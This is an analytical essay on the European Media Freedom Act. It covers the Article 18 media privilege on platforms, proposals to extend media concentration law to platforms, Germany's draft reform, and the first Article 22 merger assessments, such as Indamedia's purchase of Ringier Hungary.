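Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), the media privilege, protects news media from platforms' moderation but relies on the platforms to apply that protection. Under the version the European Union adopted in 2024, a media company must first declare to the platform that it discloses its owners, is editorially independent of governments and parties, and answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation such as a press council. It must also declare that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The platform then accepts or rejects the declaration.

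If the platform later wants to remove or demote the company's content for breaching its terms, it must give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. After that, the platform decides. The company can file a complaint, which the platform must treat as a priority. If unjustified restrictions keep happening, the company can demand talks with the platform and, if these fail, seek mediation or go to an outside dispute body. It can also ask for an opinion from the Media Board, which brings together national regulators. The Media Board (2026) notes that its opinions come late in this process, and by then most news stories are old.

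The 24-hour notice period does not apply when a platform removes illegal content or acts on its DSA duties to protect minors and reduce systemic risks. Harm to elections and public debate counts as a systemic risk, so a platform that considers a news report misleading may be able to treat the report as such a risk and skip the notice. At least initially, the platform itself decides which rule it is applying.

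Lawmakers had alternatives. Pitz reports that German publishers wanted platforms to block journalism only if it was illegal. European media associations later asked that regulators or bodies such as press councils make the final decision. That would have given the media real power to counter the platforms. Wikimedia and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among others, opposed the privilege as an attack on free expression and feared that manipulative actors could obtain it.

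*What can a media privilege look like?*, a comment on the competing drafts, recommends weighing the privilege against the alternatives. A day's notice is clearly better for a newsroom than removal without warning, but it protects the newsroom less than a binding decision by a press council. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism in Florence, considers the risks and benefits carefully balanced, partly because researchers can monitor who receives the privilege.

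Helberger has been more sceptical. In *The platform-media relationship in the European Media Freedom Act*, Van Drunen, Helberger and Fahy (2023) warned that giving the media a special position on platforms could change their role and relationships in ways that undermine media freedom.

Two of her colleagues at IViR, Papaevangelou and van Drunen (2026), have since applied the entrenchment argument to the final law. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, they argue that the EMFA risks entrenching platforms' discretion over journalism because it entrusts platforms with critical parts of the procedure. They blame the EU for underestimating platforms' material interests and relying too heavily on fair procedures and multistakeholder governance. They want structural measures instead.

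The European Commission has tried to narrow this discretion in its *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (February 2026). It recommends that platforms provide a prominent form in every official language of the countries where they operate, and that one submission cover all of a media company's accounts. It also recommends that platforms base their decisions only on the criteria in Article 18, not on whether they approve of the company's content. If a regulator or press council confirms that it oversees the company, and the other criteria are met, the platform should accept the declaration immediately.

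These recommendations address part of the criticism, since they leave platforms little choice about which media to recognise. But they are not binding interpretations of the law, and they cover the declaration rather than the later decision to remove or demote a report.

Platforms have set up the procedure for declaring media accounts in very different ways. In March, Bergmann (2026) compared them for the EBU in *Lost and found*. Meta let media companies declare all their accounts at once, while YouTube required a separate declaration for each. TikTok asked for a Word document by email, and Snapchat had no procedure yet. Bergmann was campaigning for broadcasters, but anyone could check these differences.

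It is less clear whether platforms respect the 24-hour rule. Bergmann told Pitz in September 2026 that removals and hidden demotions continued, often without notice, and that EBU members suspected TikTok in particular. TikTok rejects the accusation. The European Federation of Journalists also believes that platforms are breaking the rule. But neither the federation nor Bergmann named a case in which a platform had removed content from a registered outlet, and the German publishers' and journalists' associations and the broadcaster ZDF could not name one either.

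The platforms have published their first transparency reports under Article 18, which Pitz says give an incomplete picture. They would be incomplete even if every number were correct, because the law requires platforms to count restrictions on registered media for breaching platform terms, but not restrictions imposed to reduce systemic risks. Outlets cannot easily supply the missing figures, because a demoted post looks much like one that few people wanted to read.

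## Media concentration law for platforms and the European Media Freedom Act

Moderation rules leave much of the platforms' own influence untouched, so Helberger wants lawmakers to disperse it through media concentration law. She only sketches this remedy in her commentary. Seipp has proposed a more detailed version, and the EU and the German states have been writing their own rules.

### The limits of competition law

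When Helberger wrote, the debate over how to rein in platforms was mostly about competition law. Under the EU Merger Regulation, the European Commission examines whether a merger would significantly impede competition. Wolters Kluwer's *When the EMFA Meets the EUMR* points out that a merger can pass this test and still concentrate editorial power in one owner's hands. For example, Paramount, which owns CBS News, agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. PBS reported that the Commission attached conditions to the deal because of concentration in film distribution to cinemas.

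Competition authorities can take pluralism into account to some extent. In June 2025, the Dutch authority cleared DPG Media's purchase of the broadcaster RTL Nederland on conditions meant to protect pluralism. According to CMPF, it treated pluralism mainly as an aspect of news quality. This works if consumers get a worse product when pluralism declines, but a partisan owner may reduce pluralism while giving readers exactly what they want.

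The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds duties for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. They must give business users fair access to data and get users' consent before combining personal data from different services. Seipp and colleagues think these duties could help smaller competitors, but they object that the law is designed for economic aims rather than pluralism and largely leaves out platforms' role as suppliers of AI and infrastructure to newsrooms.

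### Helberger's alternative tools

Helberger doubts that a digital media concentration law will rely on audience measurements and ownership limits. She notes that reform efforts in Germany and Britain had done little more than identify the lack of adequate measurements as a major obstacle. Caps are also poorly suited to platforms. A television group that exceeds a cap can sell a channel, but a social network can hardly split off a third of its users, because they joined to be with the others. An ownership limit would not cover a platform that owns no newspapers but influences how many readers each newspaper gets.

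Helberger names five other tools in a single sentence without explaining any of them in detail, but her criticism of existing policy suggests what most of them would do.

- **Countervailing powers** would be institutions that can check a platform without depending on it. Helberger criticises the financial pressure on public broadcasters and the lack of investment in media innovation, so she would probably begin there.
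- **Shared control over algorithms** would end a platform's sole say over the order of its feed. Users could, for instance, choose a ranking made by an outside organisation.
- **New forms of transparency** would show who sees which political message and which goals a platform's algorithms serve.
- **Rules on political advertising** would restrict the sale of persuasive power. The EU has since adopted such rules.
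- **Separating social infrastructure from content distribution** could mean that one company keeps the accounts and contacts while others compete to select and rank posts. Users could then change their ranking service without losing their friends.

Separation would change platforms the most and raise the hardest practical questions. The company that hosts users' accounts could still favour one ranking service over another, so someone would have to supervise access. Ranking services would also need data about users' friends, who may never have agreed to share it. Shared control is easier to test, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge has already shown that outsiders can rank feeds on a small scale.

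### Seipp's digital media concentration law

Seipp surveyed the existing rules in 2023 and found that only six EU states, including Germany, Italy and Croatia, addressed online media in their audience share rules. Even in those states, the rules covered only broadcasters' on-demand services, not news websites or platforms.

Helberger organizes her own proposals by the three levels of opinion power. She wants individual citizens to have more control over recommendations, stronger data protection and easier ways to leave services that lock them in. Newsrooms should disclose the money and technology they receive from platforms, and public support should help them build their own tools. For the media ecosystem, she proposes collective bargaining with platforms, fair access to data and a duty on platforms not to discriminate between those who use their infrastructure. A media regulator and a competition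 authority should each be able to block a media merger on its own grounds.

These measures draw on eight fields of law, from consumer protection to telecommunications. Seipp offers the design as a theoretical framework rather than a draft statute, and it sets no threshold for too much opinion power. Many of the measures don't need one. For example, a right to switch off personalised ranking is useful whatever the platform's size. But an authority that wants to break up a company or stop it from growing has to show that the company is too powerful, which requires some way to measure its influence.

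### What could replace television ratings

German regulators can now learn rather little from television ratings. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of a KEK report, Germany's two big private television groups, RTL and ProSiebenSat.1, together account for just over 35 percent of viewing, and the public channels for more than 50 percent. If the two groups merged and could deduct the five percentage points for regional and third-party programmes, they would only just reach the 30 percent threshold. Audiences are also moving to platforms that the figures do not cover.

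The total time people spend on each service, which regulators could count, would be a poor measure of political influence, because politics was only a small part of what Facebook users saw in the American election study. But the Constitutional Court held that entertainment shapes opinion too, which is a reason to count all time spent, though not necessarily to give a holiday photo the same weight as a news report.

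Surveys are another option. The German media authorities ask people which media they use for information and which they consider most important, and weight each medium accordingly. Ofcom, the British media regulator, asks people which news sources they use and how often, and calculates each source's share of all the answers. Both methods allow comparisons between newspapers and television without KEK's contested weights. But if someone reads a *Spiegel* article on Facebook, both the magazine and the platform have influenced what that person knows, and it is hard to measure each one's contribution with a survey.

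Seipp quotes the media scholar Damian Tambini, who considers the consolidation of data more important than national audience share. She adds that it may be easier to establish who controls ranking and targeting than to measure their effects on readers. Focusing on control fits the definition of opinion power as an ability, but regulators would still have to combine it with some measure of reach, because control over a feed matters much more on a service with 40 million users than on one with 40,000.

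### German and British reforms

To Helberger's knowledge, Germany was the first country to impose pluralism duties on internet intermediaries. Since 2020, its media treaty has required large search engines and social networks to disclose the main criteria by which they select and rank content, and has barred them from systematically disadvantaging journalistic content without good reason. These duties protect publishers from unfair treatment, but a platform that treats every publisher alike can still have dominant opinion power.

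The German states also plan to change their concentration law. The Rundfunkkommission der Länder's *Diskussionsentwurf* (2025) states that they left it out of the first part of their reform. They took it up in the second part, and Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), an article in the magazine of the trade union ver.di, describes the draft. A single test would cover television, radio, the press, online media, platforms and AI providers. The law would presume that a company had dominant opinion power if it earned more than a set amount, provisionally four billion euros, from advertising and distribution in Germany. The company could try to rebut this presumption. The test would apply to single companies as well as to mergers, so it could cover a platform that has grown without buying other companies.

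Helberger expected lawmakers to move away from audience caps, and the draft does so, but it replaces them with another threshold, based on revenue. Revenue is easy to check and can be applied to newspapers and platforms alike, but it measures economic strength rather than influence on opinion. X would probably stay far below the threshold of four billion euros in Germany, although Christoph Schmitz-Dethlefsen of ver.di names its owner, Elon Musk, as an example of why the reform is necessary. The draft also refers to revenue from journalistic services. If only that revenue counted, the threshold would not cover most platforms, because they earn their money from advertising next to other people's posts.

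Georgios Gounalakis, the chair of KEK, also considers revenue insufficient. He would include other factors, such as how a service reaches its audience and whom it targets. He objects that the draft provides no way to stop dangers to pluralism before a company becomes dominant, although the Constitutional Court demands prevention. The draft would also turn KEK into an advisory council and give the final decision to the state media authorities. The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn expects this to make decisions faster and legally safer, but also to remove an independent expert counterweight.

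According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026), the draft would also allow the authorities to separate parts of a platform's business, and the platform would then have to open its advertising sales or content distribution to other companies. This comes close to Helberger's proposal to separate infrastructure from distribution. The states also want one in five search results or feed items to be journalistic. Helberger criticised a similar French idea in 2020 because promoting reliable sources on social media could make the platforms even more important. A quota would reduce platforms' discretion, but it would also give publishers another reason to depend on them.

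British reform has been more modest. In 2021, Ofcom recommended extending the public interest test for media mergers from newspapers and broadcasters to online news publishers. The extended test would cover news websites but not platforms that only rank their articles.

### What Article 22 requires

The EU tried to regulate media ownership in the 1990s and failed. Article 22 EMFA now requires every member state to have a media plurality test, which assesses how a media merger affects pluralism and editorial independence. States must require companies to notify relevant mergers in advance and must set criteria and deadlines, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Media mergers*. The national media regulator must carry out the assessment or take a substantial part in it, and the assessment must be separate from the review under competition law.

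The authorities have to consider:

1. the effect on public opinion and on the diversity of media, taking into account the online environment and the companies' other business interests;
2. the safeguards for editorial independence;
3. whether the companies could survive without the merger, and whether there are alternatives;
4. the findings on media freedom in the Commission's annual rule of law report, where relevant;
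5. any commitments the companies offer to protect pluralism and editorial independence.

If the merger is likely to affect the EU's internal market for media, the national authority must also consult the Media Board. Article 22 does not require states to prohibit mergers that threaten pluralism. Luxembourg's draft law, for instance, gives its regulator no power to impose sanctions, according to CMPF's *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (2026).

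Because authorities consider whether the companies could survive alone, there is room for what Carlini and Parcu, in *How article 22 aims to tackle market power*, call a defensive merger. Two struggling publishers may argue that they can withstand competition from platforms only if they merge. If the authorities agree, the merger creates a stronger counterweight to the platforms but removes an independent owner. Germany faces the same trade-off in competition law. BKM's *Bundeskabinett bringt Novelle des Wettbewerbsrecht auf den Weg* (2026) announced plans to make rescue mergers in the press easier.

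### Two hypothetical mergers

Article 22 applies only if at least one media service provider takes part in the merger. A platform's purchase of a national newspaper would meet this condition. The authority could then take into account that the platform also controls a feed through which the newspaper's competitors reach their readers, and could ask the platform to promise not to favour its own newspaper. Germany's current concentration law would not cover the purchase because neither company is a national television broadcaster.

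Suppose instead that the platform bought a company whose AI software many newsrooms use to research and edit articles. The deal could give the platform influence inside dozens of newspapers, but a software company is not normally a media service provider. According to Recital 11 of the EMFA, a very large platform that exercises editorial control may itself count as a media service provider. It is unclear whether editorial control over one part of its service would be enough to bring a purchase unrelated to that part under Article 22.

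If Article 22 did not apply, the EU could assess the deal only under merger control, as a legal scholar argues in ProMarket. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper would have to inform the Commission in advance, but this would not give the Commission a new ground to prohibit the deal. Article 22 therefore probably does not cover the merger that would add most to systemic opinion power, although it does cover one like Springer's. It also does not apply when a platform gains influence without a merger, which is how platforms acquired most of their influence.

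### Whether to include platforms

Seipp, Helberger and their two co-authors criticise these limits. They welcome the EMFA as the first EU regulation to address opinion power directly, but argue that the phrase "online environment" is too vague to capture dependence on a platform's infrastructure. They also fear that local publishers will merge out of economic necessity and pass the test, even if the merger leaves fewer independent newsrooms.

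In 2023, before the EU adopted the final law, Elda Brogi and colleagues warned that counting platforms as media in these assessments could make the new rules very difficult to implement and cause them to overlap with the DMA. Seipp and colleagues quote this objection and largely accept it. They too think simply adding platforms to Article 22 would be inadequate. They would rather complement media law with what the legal scholar Christoph Busch calls a "platform infrastructure law", which would give platforms public-interest duties as providers of infrastructure.

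The concern about implementation is serious, since regulators have no agreed way of comparing a feed with a newspaper. The overlap with competition law is less of a problem. Two German authorities examined the Springer merger for different reasons, and Article 22 requires an assessment alongside the one under competition law. Media concentration law could also cover acquisitions of companies that supply essential technology to newsrooms, without classifying every platform as a media company. Authorities would have to decide which suppliers are essential, but that is easier than measuring the opinion power of a whole platform.

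### The first cases

Article 22 has applied since 8 August 2025, but it takes effect only through national law. CMPF's survey shows how far the member states had got by May 2026:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| New law adopted | Croatia, Finland, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Implementation under way | Denmark, Germany |
| Draft law or proposal | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain |
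| Existing law may suffice | Italy, Portugal |
| No draft law | Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania, Malta, Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia |

The new laws mostly repeat the wording of Article 22 without explaining how to apply it. The Commission is supposed to issue guidelines but had not done so by mid-2026. In the meantime, the Media Board wrote internal guidance.

The Board's first opinion concerned Indamedia's purchase of Ringier Hungary, the publisher of the tabloid *Blikk*, on 31 October 2025. Indamedia is one of Hungary's largest media groups, and CMPF reports that observers regard it as close to the government. No Hungarian authority had assessed how the purchase would affect pluralism, so the Board acted on its own initiative. Lacourt (2026) reports in *Media Board opinion on the acquisition of Ringier Hungary by Indamedia* that the Board concluded the deal endangered pluralism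 and editorial independence.

The Board published this opinion on 10 April 2026, two days before the Hungarian election and more than five months after the purchase. Ferrari (2026) notes in *Hungary's Indamedia–Ringier media deal tests new EU pluralism oversight* that the opinion is not binding. MLex's *Indamedia-Ringier media merger faces Hungary probe after EU opinion* reports that Hungary's competition authority later opened a review of the completed deal, citing new information. The opinion may have contributed to the review, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

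The Board gave no formal opinion on Rossel's purchase of its rival IPM in Belgium, which would give Rossel full or shared control of every printed French-language daily in the country. The Belgian media regulator had no suitable procedure and referred the case to the Board, which expressed concern but called the merger essentially national. Yet the Hungarian merger also mainly affected one national audience. The Board justified its intervention there by a combination of factors, including ownership concentration and the lack of any national assessment. Companies can hardly predict from these two cases when the Board will intervene.

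Other authorities have begun to use Article 22. KEK applied its criteria when it reviewed MFE's takeover of ProSiebenSat.1, although the deal predated the new rules. KEK found the takeover harmless because it hardly changed the broadcaster's position in Germany. According to its *Deliverables*, the Media Board issued an opinion in September 2026 on Sweden's draft assessment of the Paramount deal. In all these mergers, the buyer was a traditional media group, so nobody has yet tested how Article 22 would apply to a platform.

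### How far the idea has travelled

Most of the work that develops Helberger's idea comes from IViR in Amsterdam, including Seipp's design and the articles Seipp and Helberger wrote with de Vreese and Ausloos. Elsewhere, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of Helberger's commentary in November 2020, and Reviglio and colleagues at CMPF put "opinion power" in the title of their 2025 study of social media. CMPF had already worked with IViR and two other universities on a 2022 study of media pluralism online, so the 2025 study takes the idea outside Amsterdam but keeps it within a fairly small network of researchers.

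It is harder to show that she has influenced lawmakers. Seipp and colleagues see Recital 11 as recognition that platforms have opinion power, but this does not show where the drafters got the idea. The German states already had the term from Germany's Constitutional Court. KEK has warned about the shift to large platforms since 2018, and Helberger cites its report of that year in her commentary. She also wrote a report for an academy in Berlin, so German officials may well know her work, but they could have written much of their draft without it.
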